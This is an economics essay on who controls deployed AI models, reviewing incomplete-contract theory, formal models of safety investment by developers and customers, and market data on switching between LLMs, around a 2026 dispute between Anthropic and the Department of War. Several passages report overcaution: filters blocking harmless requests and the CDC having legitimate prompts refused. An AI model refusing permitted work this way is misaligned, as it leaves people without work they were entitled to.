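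Grossman and Hart find some support for their theory in the insurance industry, where either the company or the agent can own the list of clients. In property and casualty insurance, clients are more likely to renew if the agent serves them well, and agents who own their lists generate about 65 percent of premiums. In life insurance, where clients are less likely to switch, such agents generate about 12 percent. The theory predicts this difference, though a client list is a much simpler asset than an AI model.

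*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership more narrowly, as the ability to exclude others from using an asset. Its example is a chef on a yacht who could spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree. An equal three-way split gives him 80, less than the 100 he would spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this particular skipper. He splits the 240 with the customer, gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

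An integrator that adapts its product to one government agency is in much the same position as the chef. It has to share the gains with both the developer and the agency if the developer can cut off the model, but only with the agency if the agency has secured its own access. So a developer's power to cut off the model can discourage companies further down the supply chain from investing, even if the developer never uses that power.

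By this definition, a developer has given up control of a copy of its model if it hands the copy over for use on a closed network and can't shut it down, no matter what the contract forbids. The developer can still refuse to give the customer the next version.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Under the theory, the best arrangement is the one that is best for the two parties combined. In the example, the customer should have control because its project adds 16 and the safeguards add only 10. If the safeguards would also prevent 30 of harm to other people, they are worth 40 to society as a whole, and the developer should have control. But the two parties will still give control to the customer, because the 30 doesn't affect either of them.

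Giving control to the developer doesn't guarantee that outsiders are safe either, since a customer can still pay the developer to allow a harmful use. An "any lawful use" clause leaves outsiders' protection to legislatures, courts and regulators, which is reasonable if the law covers the relevant uses. But laws, like contracts, are incomplete, and legislators may not have foreseen what a new model can do. When the customer is a government department, it also has to interpret the laws it works under, at least until a court rules on them, so it makes some of the decisions that the clause was supposed to leave to the law.

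### Quality that a contract can't specify

A supplier can keep every written promise and still provide a poor service. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should hire a contractor to run a service such as a prison and when it should use its own employees. In their model, whoever runs the service can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs, which usually lower quality. The contract is too vague to rule out either.

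A contractor who controls the prison can cut costs without permission. He keeps all the savings and ignores the effect on quality. Suppose a cut saves 10, lowers quality by 8 and takes 5 worth of effort to work out. The contractor gains 5, but society as a whole loses 3. A government employee would need permission and could get at most half of the net benefit of 2, so he wouldn't put in 5 worth of effort to gain 1.

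The employee also has less reason to make improvements. If an improvement is worth 12 and takes effort worth 5, the contractor negotiates a payment of 6 and makes it. An employee whom the government could easily replace might get only 3, and so wouldn't make it. Contractors are therefore always cheaper in this model, but their work may be better or worse. The case for using employees is strongest when cost cuts badly damage quality and contractors have little advantage in improving it.

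Safeguards on an AI model are similarly hard to specify. A contract can require the developer to filter dangerous requests, but a court would struggle to judge how carefully the developer tested the filter. A cheap filter may let dangerous requests through or block harmless ones. The customer soon notices when the filter blocks harmless requests, but it may never find out that dangerous ones got through, especially if they hurt someone else.

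Hart and colleagues argue that competition discourages suppliers from offering poor quality if their customers can judge it and go elsewhere. Competition between AI vendors should therefore do more to reduce unnecessary refusals than to improve protection against harms that customers don't see.

A government could instead run an open-weight model with its own staff. These employees would gain little from skimping on safeguards, but they would also have little reason to improve them. The basic model assumes that officials act for society as a whole, which is a generous assumption about a department whose work would be easier without the safeguards. When Hart and colleagues drop this assumption, politicians who take bribes contract out too much, and those who reward supporters with public jobs contract out too little.

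### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Formal authority is of little use to someone who lacks information about the decision.

In their model, a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate can recommend one. Each may or may not learn what the projects are worth. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she accepts the subordinate's recommendation if their interests overlap enough, because choosing blindly could be worse. If the superior finds out 20 percent of the time and the subordinate 90 percent, the superior decides in 20 percent of cases, the subordinate decides in 72 percent, and in the other 8 percent neither knows enough to choose a project.

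A developer that can forbid certain uses but can't see what happens on the customer's network has formal authority but very little real authority. A customer with a contractual right to any lawful use can be in a similar position, because the developer usually knows much more about why the model refuses a request and what else retraining it would change. A customer that can't tell a technical limit from a deliberate restriction may have to accept the developer's explanation.

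Monitoring gives the developer more real authority, but in the model, subordinates put less effort into finding good projects if they expect their superior to overrule them. They may also share less information when their interests differ from hers. A customer that expects the developer to prohibit any new use it describes has a reason not to describe it. A developer that gives up some of its right to interfere may therefore learn more about how customers use its model.

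The superior in the model can also always overrule her subordinate, which a developer without technical access can't do, however well informed it is.

### Reassuring the customer

Customers who expect hold-up can protect themselves, but this costs money. Hart describes a power plant that could save on transport by building next to a coal mine. The mine could then demand a high price for the kind of coal the plant needs, so the plant may choose a site halfway between several mines. An AI customer can similarly build its systems to work with several models and do without features that only one offers. Klein and colleagues mention standby facilities, which a company pays for mainly to strengthen its position in case its supplier makes new demands.

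The supplier also loses when customers are this cautious, so it may want to limit its own power. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that a monopolist can earn more by committing to let in a competitor later. Customers know that the monopolist can't otherwise guarantee low prices after they have paid to set up its product. The commitment raises profit only if setup costs are large.

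The customer whose project costs 20 to set up and is worth 36 doesn't invest, so the developer earns nothing. If the developer licenses its model to a second supplier that will charge 10 after setup, the customer keeps 26, nets 6 and invests. The developer can then earn up to 10 by matching the second supplier's price. If setup cost only 5, the customer would invest even without a second supplier and the developer would earn 18, so licensing to a rival would reduce its earnings by at least 8.

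A second supplier protects a customer less against changes to safety restrictions than against price increases. If two cloud companies sell the same model under the developer's usage policy, the customer can switch when one raises its price, but a change in the policy affects both. To protect the customer from policy changes, the second supplier would need the right to set its own restrictions, and the developer could not then stop a dangerous use that it discovered later. A developer that cares about its restrictions may prefer to promise a notice period, continued access to the old version, or repayment of the customer's setup costs if a new restriction makes the project useless.

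Second sources can also discourage the original supplier from investing. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* analyses a supplier that must build capacity while the buyer keeps the option of switching. This option is valuable to the buyer but reduces the supplier's expected profit, which affects its initial decisions. A developer that expects a customer to replace it soon has less reason to pay for safeguards designed around that customer's work.

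Another remedy is to transfer control after an event that both sides can verify. Hart cites a study of venture capital contracts by Kaplan and Strömberg, in which investors often gain control of a start-up if its earnings or net worth fall below an agreed level. An AI contract could similarly let the customer decide on new uses until the model fails an independent test or causes a confirmed incident, and then allow the developer to tighten the safeguards. This would be difficult on a classified network, where the developer may be unable to confirm an incident.

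Reputation can enforce promises that are too vague for a court to enforce. Klein and colleagues stress that a company which exploits one partner risks losing future business. A developer that cuts off a customer without warning may frighten its other customers. The risk of a bad reputation restrains a government buyer less if developers need its contracts too much to turn them down.

### Objections to the theory

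Schmitz, an economist at the University of Cologne, describes the incomplete-contracts approach as the leading modern theory of why companies do some things themselves and buy others. The approach relies on a strong assumption, that the parties can predict what an open decision will be worth to them but cannot write a clause about it. Grossman and Hart reply that a manager can estimate the value of a future service without knowing which service it will be, and that describing the right action for every situation would cost too much. This fits AI contracts well, since a developer can expect to find some new uses troubling without being able to name them.

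They concede that it is "very strong" to assume that the parties can't contract on any part of their investments, decisions or benefits. If an investment can be specified, the parties can agree on who pays for it. A developer could pay part of a customer's setup costs in return for the right to change its restrictions later. Hart accepts this and replies that the theory only requires some part of the investment to be impossible to contract on. For instance, an AI customer can show invoices for software, but it would have trouble proving how well its staff had redesigned their work around the model.

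Control over an asset also gives less power if only one person can use the asset properly. In Grossman and Hart's example, a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer may be no more able than before to make the lawyer do a particular job. A government that obtained a model's weights might still need the developer's researchers to retrain the model, and they could refuse or resign.

Hart's approach assumes that renegotiation is free and always succeeds, which is the assumption that fits the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War least well. Hart contrasts his approach with Oliver Williamson's, which was mostly concerned with wasteful bargaining after the contract is signed. Williamson's emphasis seems closer to what happened in 2026. If talks can fail, the residual control right matters even more, because whoever has it can impose their decision instead of only getting a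 better price.

But the Department also threatened Anthropic with measures that didn't come from their contract. Grossman and Hart define an owner's rights as those that the owner has not given away and that "the government or some other party has not taken by force". Their theory explains how two parties would divide control by agreement, but doesn't cover what one party can take without the other's consent.

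## Formal models of safety in AI supply chains

In three recent models, a developer and the firms that use or build on its AI model are separate decision makers, and each spends money on safety only as far as it gains from doing so. All three models are purely theoretical, and any numbers in them are illustrative.

### Customers who pay for safer AI models

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one developer that sells access to a language model to at least two competing firms. These firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses money from such an accident, through a fine or a damaged reputation, while the developer loses nothing directly.

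The developer moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the developer over the access fee, decides how much more safety training to do itself, and finally decides how much to sell. Every company maximises its own profit and anticipates the later steps.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of data points that go into it. Each firm collects:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

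- k* is the number of data points the firm collects itself, and k_m is the total amount of safety training it wants.
- n is the number the developer collects, plus one to represent the AI model's baseline safety.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's data carry over to the firm's own work.
- b is the cost, per unit sold, of the accidents that more training could prevent.
- β measures how quickly those accidents become rarer as the data increase.
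- A is how much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises. It depends on the size of the market and on competition.
- λ is what each data point costs the firm.

A firm keeps collecting data until the next data point would cost more than it would save in accident costs, and the formula follows from this comparison.

Suppose β is 1 and bA/λ is 10,000, so each firm wants 100 points' worth of training. Suppose also ρ is ½, so the developer's data are worth only their square root to a firm. If the developer collects 2,500 points, they are worth 50 to each firm, which collects another 50 itself. If the developer collects 3,600, they are worth 60 and each firm collects only 40. Each firm's total stays at 100 until the developer collects more than 10,000 points. Up to then, extra data from the developer saves the firms money but doesn't make their products safer.

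The developer does this work because firms will pay a higher fee for an AI model that saves them money, but the developer receives only part of the saving. Suppose there are 200 firms on a flat subscription, each data point costs 1 whoever collects it, and bargaining splits the gains equally. Collecting 10,000 points instead of 2,500 would cost the developer another 7,500 and save each firm another 50, or 10,000 in total. The developer would get half of that saving, 5,000, which is less than the added cost, so it stops at 2,500 points.

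When firms compete, one with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Because it ignores the rivals' losses, it invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. With ten firms, β at 1, and products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas give twice as much safety training as the industry would choose collectively.

But more competitors also leave each firm with fewer sales, so it gains less from lowering its cost per sale. Going from two firms to ten, with everything else the same, cuts the amount of training each firm wants by a third. The developer may make up for this, since its work serves all the firms at once and earns it more when there are more of them. So competition keeps safety above the level that would suit the industry as a whole, but adding competitors can still make safety worse.

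Changing who is liable for accidents may not improve safety. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover it and safety stays the same, much as in Coase's example of the rancher and the farmer. Adding to the total liability usually increases safety training, but can reduce it if most of the new cost comes from accidents that training can't prevent.

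Tsoy's results apply to everyday errors such as toxic language or bad advice, not to catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike, that access to the AI model doesn't let one firm drive out the others, and that more safety training never makes the model less useful. The last assumption excludes customers who object when the model refuses a request.

Tsoy discusses competing developers only in an appendix. There, an alternative developer gives each firm a better outside option, which lowers the access fee but doesn't change how much anyone invests in safety. A firm that uses an open-weight model has to do all the extra safety training itself, and total investment in safety is generally lower.

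### A rule for only one of the companies

A company that makes software for summarising doctors' clinical notes would probably adapt a general-purpose AI model. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* uses this example to explain a formal model from Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026). They find that a weak safety rule that applies only to the software company can make the product less safe than no rule.

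A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist (here, the software company) or both. The developer then sets the AI model's safety level, which the specialist can raise but not lower. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue in proportions that don't depend on who did the work. Each maximises its share minus its own costs. Either can withdraw, in which case both get nothing.

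The published model covers performance as well as safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's 2025 draft, also called *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, has a simpler version with safety alone:

developer's profit = δry − c₀x²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

Here x is the safety level the developer reaches, y is the safety level of the finished product, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and δ is the developer's share. The cost coefficients c₀ and c₁ multiply squared terms because each further improvement costs more than the last.

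Suppose that r is 1, the companies share revenue equally, and both costs are 0.01. The results under different rules are:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 49 for the product | 0 | 49 | 24.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 for the product | 29 | 100 | 41.4 | 0 |
| 50 for the developer, 100 for the product | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

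Without a rule, each company contributes 25, so the product reaches a safety level of 50. A rule requiring at least 49 makes the product slightly less safe, because the developer can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist has to reach 49 to sell anything. The developer loses 0.5 in revenue but saves 6.25 in costs, and the specialist barely breaks even.

With these numbers, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 backfires, and the lowest of them reduces safety by almost a quarter. If the minimum is below 37.5, the developer does better by carrying on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in this simple version whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer's share is larger. In their simulations of the fuller model, where the companies also negotiate the split after learning of the rule, some rules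 still backfired, but only within a narrow range and with a modest loss of safety.

A strict rule that applies only to the specialist improves safety but leaves the specialist worse off. If the product must reach a safety level of 100, the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist from giving up and takes all the profit.

Rules that bind both companies can leave both better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company earns 25 instead of 18.8. Promising each other to do more wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had contributed 50, the specialist would earn the most by adding 25 instead of the promised 50. The specialist would then earn 31.3 and the developer 12.5, which is less than the developer earns without any agreement. The rule works as a commitment device, holding both companies to a promise they would otherwise break.

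A contract could do the same if it required a certain amount of safety work from each side, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that simple revenue sharing is not the best contract available. But a court may be unable to judge the quality of the work, a problem Hart, Shleifer and Vishny described for prisons.

Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to the lack of explicit competition and bargaining in their model. The most important difference is probably how a firm reacts when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, the firm makes up the whole shortfall even without a rule, so a weak rule changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same 25 whatever the developer does, unless a rule forces it to do more.

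The clinical software company might struggle to make up the difference because, as Fast Company Middle East points out, it can't easily identify weaknesses it inherits from the underlying AI model. That makes backfiring more plausible. But the formal model shows only that backfiring can happen, and it doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

### Good paperwork and a locked-in customer

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) ask why harm persists even when vendors publish safety documents and pass standard evaluations. In their model, a vendor first chooses how easily others can check its system (auditability, t) and how much it actually does to prevent harm (mitigation, e). The customer observes both, decides whether to buy, and chooses how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs and there is evidence of it, a regulator can penalise the vendor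 and the customer can recover some of its loss.

The vendor maximises its benefit from the sale minus its costs and expected penalties. The customer maximises the value of the system minus both its spending on integration and monitoring and the harm it can't recover.

The switching cost, s, represents lock-in. A customer with good evidence can recover a share δ/(1 + s) of the harm, instead of δ. If δ is 1, a customer with a switching cost of 1 can recover half the harm, and one with a switching cost of 9 only a tenth. A locked-in customer gains less from evidence, so it monitors less. The vendor is then less likely to face a penalty and spends less on mitigation.

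Auditability stays at the minimum the vendor needs to make the sale, because anything more costs money and makes penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less mitigation than would be best for society.

In their example, the probability of harm is 0.60 without any mitigation:

| Setting | Switching cost | Exposure to independent audits | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
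|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audits | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The vendor's auditability is 0.2 in every row, so a buyer who looked only at the paperwork couldn't tell the three settings apart.

With the same equations, even a switching cost of zero lowers the probability of harm only to about 0.21. Independent audits are much more effective in this example, because an exposure of 0.42 is enough to eliminate harm however locked in the customer is. The audits in the last row would therefore have eliminated harm even without easier switching.

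Burnat and Davidson propose four measures:

- **Audit rights** give independent evaluators access that the vendor doesn't control.
- **Portability** lowers the switching cost, through compatible interfaces, materials that customers can take with them, and regular new tenders.
- **Incident reporting** gets evidence to the regulator by another route.
- **Outcome-linked liability** attaches a penalty to the harm itself, so a vendor can't reduce it by making its system harder to check.

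The paper applies the distinction between paperwork and independent checking to the EU's AI Act. Documents that stay under the provider's control mainly raise the provider's auditability, while evaluations by the EU's AI Office expose the provider to independent checks. Audits by a firm that depends on the vendor, or that can't publish its findings, would add little.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the customer buys any system that meets the auditability minimum, even though the customer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done. A vendor therefore can't win more sales or charge a higher price by making its system safer. This assumption may fit a public body that buys from a list of certified products, but it doesn't fit the Department of War, which tests every new Claude model before using it. The formal model also has only one vendor and one period, so the vendor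 has no reputation to protect and the switching cost is taken as given.

### Competition and the power to veto

In all three models, safety costs money and each company counts only its own share of the benefit. The models differ on what happens when customers get better alternatives. In Tsoy's model, customers pay a lower fee and get the same level of safety. In Burnat and Davidson's, customers get a safer system because a vendor that faces closer monitoring spends more on mitigation. Laufer and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case, since its specialists work in separate fields and don't compete.

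The two models' results differ because a developer can charge for safety in Tsoy's model but not in Burnat and Davidson's. In Tsoy's model, a customer with a good alternative therefore bargains over the fee, as in the bargaining models with flexible prices. In Burnat and Davidson's, safety depends on penalties. Tsoy's model better fits a large customer that negotiates its own price and can judge an AI model's safety, while Burnat and Davidson's better fits one that pays a published rate and relies on certificates.

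None of the models includes a dispute over a safety restriction. The firms in Tsoy's model and the specialists in Laufer and colleagues' model can add to the developer's safety work but can't undo it, so the models exclude by assumption any customer who wants a restriction lifted. The customers in these models also want some safety, because accidents cost them money or a safer product sells for more. A government agency using an AI model for surveillance may lose nothing when the people it watches are harmed. If so, b is zero in Tsoy's expression and the agency wants no safety training.

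In Burnat and Davidson's model, the customer monitors the vendor, whereas Anthropic wanted to limit what its customer did. The models are therefore better at explaining how much safety a company will pay for than who can veto a use.

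## Market data: how easily customers can replace a model

At a fixed price, a customer accepts a restriction if the loss it causes is smaller than the model's quality advantage over the alternative plus the cost of switching. Price lists include neither quantity, so economists infer both from what customers do. The data suggest that many businesses could change models with little technical effort but mostly keep the one they have. For military and other accredited users, replacing a model can take months.

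### Measuring substitutability

The most direct evidence is how customers respond to prices. If a rival raises its price by 1 percent and demand for a model rises by 0.5 percent, the cross-price elasticity is 0.5. A higher number means closer substitutes. An own-price elasticity of −2 means that demand for a model falls by 2 percent when its own price rises by 1 percent.

If customers use an old model less as soon as a new one appears, they probably consider the two interchangeable. The number of firms that use several models at once also indicates how easily customers can switch, since a firm with working code and a contract for a second model can move to it quickly.

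The switching rate, meaning the share of customers who change their main model in a given period, is harder to interpret. A low rate could mean that customers are stuck or that they are satisfied. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much time and money customers spend on rewriting prompts, testing, retraining staff and getting approvals. Companies rarely publish those figures, so the main studies rely on prices, releases and customers' use of several models.

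### Prices on a marketplace

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can send requests to hundreds of models through one interface. They can also name a fallback model for when their first choice fails, so switching should be at least as easy there as anywhere else. They pay a 5.5 percent fee when they buy credits. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes. A token is a word or part of a word, and model developers charge by the token.

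*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, analysed 27 weeks of this data, from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models barely changed, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 products with more variable average prices, such as one developer's flagship models or its cheapest ones. Sellers can charge more for popular products, which makes it hard to see the effect of price on demand. Lisk therefore used only the part of each price that could be predicted from the number and quality of competing products.

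The own-price elasticity was −0.78. The average cross-price elasticity was 0.126 between two open-weight products or two closed ones, but only 0.008 between an open-weight product and a closed one. So if the price of one closed product rose by 10 percent, demand for another closed product would rise by about 1.3 percent and demand for an open-weight product by less than 0.1 percent.

The own-price elasticity of −0.78 is uncertain because it depends on the assumed size of the whole market. Assuming a smaller market changes it to −1.10. An elasticity of −0.78 would also mean that a developer could earn more by raising its price, since its sales would fall by a smaller percentage than its price rose. Either the estimate understates how strongly customers respond to price, or developers are keeping prices low to win customers. The contrast between the two groups is more reliable, since it barely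 changed under different assumptions about market size. If customers respond to restrictions as they do to prices, those who dislike one closed model's restrictions will mostly switch to another closed model, whose developer has its own restrictions.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. For open-weight models that several companies host, it compares hosts of the same model on the same day. A host that charged 1 percent more got about 1.1 percent less use. That is a weak response for nearly identical products, although hosts differ in speed and reliability. Even some of this response may come from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host partly by price when the customer hasn't specified one.

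Customers also passed up much larger savings. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. Yet open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was about 25 percent in January 2025, rose to 45 percent by August and fell back to 25 percent by December. The paper's introduction puts the share consistently below 30 percent, which doesn't match its weekly figures. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss important differences in capability, or that customers worry about reputation, privacy and support.

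Use of cheap models grew sharply in 2026. *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (eWeek, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures showing that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, handled roughly 60 percent of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter. The same article gives a second estimate of 63 percent in early July, up from less than 10 percent a year earlier. Park, writing for Forkast and citing a CNBC investigation, gives a weekly peak of 46 percent of enterprise tokens. These press figures are hard to reconcile, but even the lowest suggests that businesses will use unfamiliar suppliers when the saving is large enough. Some of the growth may be new work rather than work moved from American models.

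OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the tokens used worldwide each month, according to *AI Premium*, a 2026 working paper. Demirer and colleagues describe its customers as disproportionately young companies and startups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use, so a bank or a ministry may behave quite differently.

Customers who pay published rates face a nearly fixed price, as the bargaining models assume. Sellers of closed models changed a model's price in only 1.8 percent of weeks, compared with 5.5 percent for open-weight models, and most closed models never changed from their launch price. Large customers may negotiate discounts that don't appear in these data.

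### What happens when a new model appears

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Demirer and colleagues tracked the use of leading models on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The same thing happened when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 a few months later.

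Other releases took little demand from existing models. xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model, in late August 2025 and made it free in a popular coding app. It won a large share of the market within a week, but use of the other leading models continued on trend. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study by Fradkin, likewise found that some releases mostly attract new users while others mostly take demand from existing models.

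These comparisons assume nothing else disturbed the market around each launch. They also use total tokens, so they can't show whether a particular customer moved. Still, they suggest the closest substitute for a model is often the same developer's next version. A customer that upgrades stays under the same usage policy and accepts whatever refusals the developer has trained into the new model.

Market shares changed a lot even though few releases hurt their rivals, probably because the market was growing. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and the ten models that held about 60 percent of use in December had not existed in February. In Lisk's data, weekly use grew from 3.2 trillion tokens to 9.9 trillion in six months. In such a market, a developer can lose share quickly even if all its customers stay, because new work goes elsewhere. Developers therefore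 have some reason to worry about restrictions that put off new customers, even if existing ones rarely leave.

### Using several models at once

Demirer and colleagues tracked individual firms on Azure. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent to nearly 50 percent. But most firms using several models still used one of them for over 90 percent of their work. The researchers conclude that these firms were mainly experimenting.

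Even these numbers probably overstate how well firms could cope with losing a developer. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure in this period, so many of the firms with two models must have had two from OpenAI. A second OpenAI model helps if the first breaks down, but not if the firm objects to OpenAI's usage policy.

Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* found that app makers on OpenRouter mix models more. They have less to set up, since one account gives them access to every developer's models on the marketplace. The paper also found that demand for particular models persists even though switching looks easy.

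### How long a lead lasts

A developer can impose a more burdensome restriction on customers if its model is far ahead of the alternatives. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Between February 2024 and Epoch's 2026 analysis, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

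The leads are often small as well. Epoch's scores gave some support to Hegseth's claim in February 2026 that the Department of War had many other vendors:

| Model | Developer | Release | Index score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.8 to 164.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 | 152.3 to 163.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | 152.5 to 163.0 |

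The three models' scores are less than a point apart, and the uncertainty about each score is more than ten times the differences between them. These scores are for the commercial versions, but the Department was using Claude Gov.

Open-weight models are further behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

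The lag is longer for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. It finds that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but describes its data as imperfect. Some testers ran the open-weight models through outside hosts, which may have made them look worse than they are.

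The open-weight models near the top of Epoch's index, such as GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are Chinese. A customer that can't use Chinese models, for legal or security reasons, has a weaker alternative. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 12 points below GLM-5.2. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

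For many customers, these gaps don't matter. Demirer and colleagues scored models on a different index and found that 90 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best available model scored above 0.7. On average, programmers used the most capable models and translators used the least capable. A translation company that objects to a restriction may find an open-weight model good enough today, while a company that needs the best cyber capabilities would have to accept a model half a year behind.

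### Why similar scores don't make models interchangeable

An index score averages many tests, so two models with the same score can be good at different things. On OpenRouter, no model led in all twelve categories of use that Demirer and colleagues examined, and models with similar scores were often the favourites for different uses.

Customers also care about things that capability tests don't cover. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used data from LMArena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and found that their tastes differed mainly over style, including readability, length, tone and formatting. A customer may be able to change some of these by rewriting its prompts, but a company whose software expects answers in a particular format has to test every change.

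Claude 4 had better benchmark scores than Claude 3.7, cost the same and came from the same developer. Many customers switched at once, but demand for Claude 3.7 remained substantial. This suggests that a rival model that only matches another model's benchmark scores may not replace it for every customer either.

Capability scores are also a poor guide to a model's restrictions. The index that Demirer and colleagues use combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions. None is designed to measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests, such as those about infectious diseases. Two models with identical scores could have had very different value for the CDC, which had its prompts refused.

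### Concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. Demirer and colleagues found scores between 3,000 and 5,000 in many categories on OpenRouter in 2025, including programming, health and marketing. Translation scored close to 8,000. The market as a whole was less concentrated because different developers led in different categories. The largest developer usually had between 25 and 50 percent of all use, and the second-largest between 15 and 30 percent.

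In Lisk's later data, the five largest developers (Google, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek) had 87.1 percent of the tokens. New companies have mostly entered with open-weight models. By December 2025, OpenRouter had listed models from 75 developers of open-weight models but only ten developers of closed models, a number that had not grown since April.

High concentration doesn't necessarily give a developer the power to insist on its restrictions, because that power depends on what else customers could choose, and concentration only measures what they have chosen. Translation is the most concentrated category, but translators mostly use cheap models with modest scores, so they could probably replace their favourite easily. Conversely, having five large developers in the market doesn't help a customer whose network has approved only one of them.

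### Accreditation and integration

Switching costs vary enormously with how a customer uses the model:

| Customer | What switching involves | Evidence on timing |
|---|---|---|
| App maker on OpenRouter | Choosing another model, then adjusting and testing prompts | Grok Code Fast 1 won a large market share within a week |
| Government contractor with a model inside its product | Finding a replacement, then rebuilding and retesting the product | Trade associations reported redesigns but no typical duration |
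| Military user on a classified network | Finding a cleared supplier, testing its model and removing the old one | 18 months to vet Anthropic and up to six months to remove Claude |

The military figures cover Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance and the phase-out of Claude, and come from the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In June 2025, Claude also received the highest US cloud-security authorisations for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. In a memo of 5 March 2026, the Department told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

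Replacing Claude could take less than two years, the sum of these periods, because the 18 months are how long one supplier waited for its own clearance. A competitor that already has clearance doesn't have to wait again, and a new one can apply while the Department is still using Claude. The vetting time matters most when no other cleared supplier has a suitable model, because a customer can then threaten to leave, but both sides know it can't do so soon.

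President Trump and Hegseth set the six-month deadline, and the Department might have needed less time or more to replace Claude. The court blocked the measures on 26 March, before the six months were over. But the government had just called Anthropic's products a threat to national security, so it is unlikely to have chosen to keep them for another six months if the military could have replaced them in a week. Several civilian agencies cut off access within days, which shows that they could manage without Claude for a time but doesn't show that they had found an equally good replacement.

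Contractors faced costs too. Their trade associations told the court that members would have to "reengineer their government offerings" to keep their military contracts. Some had already used Claude to help produce parts of their products and didn't know what the rules required them to do about those parts. A customer may therefore depend on a model in places its own records don't show. In early March, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

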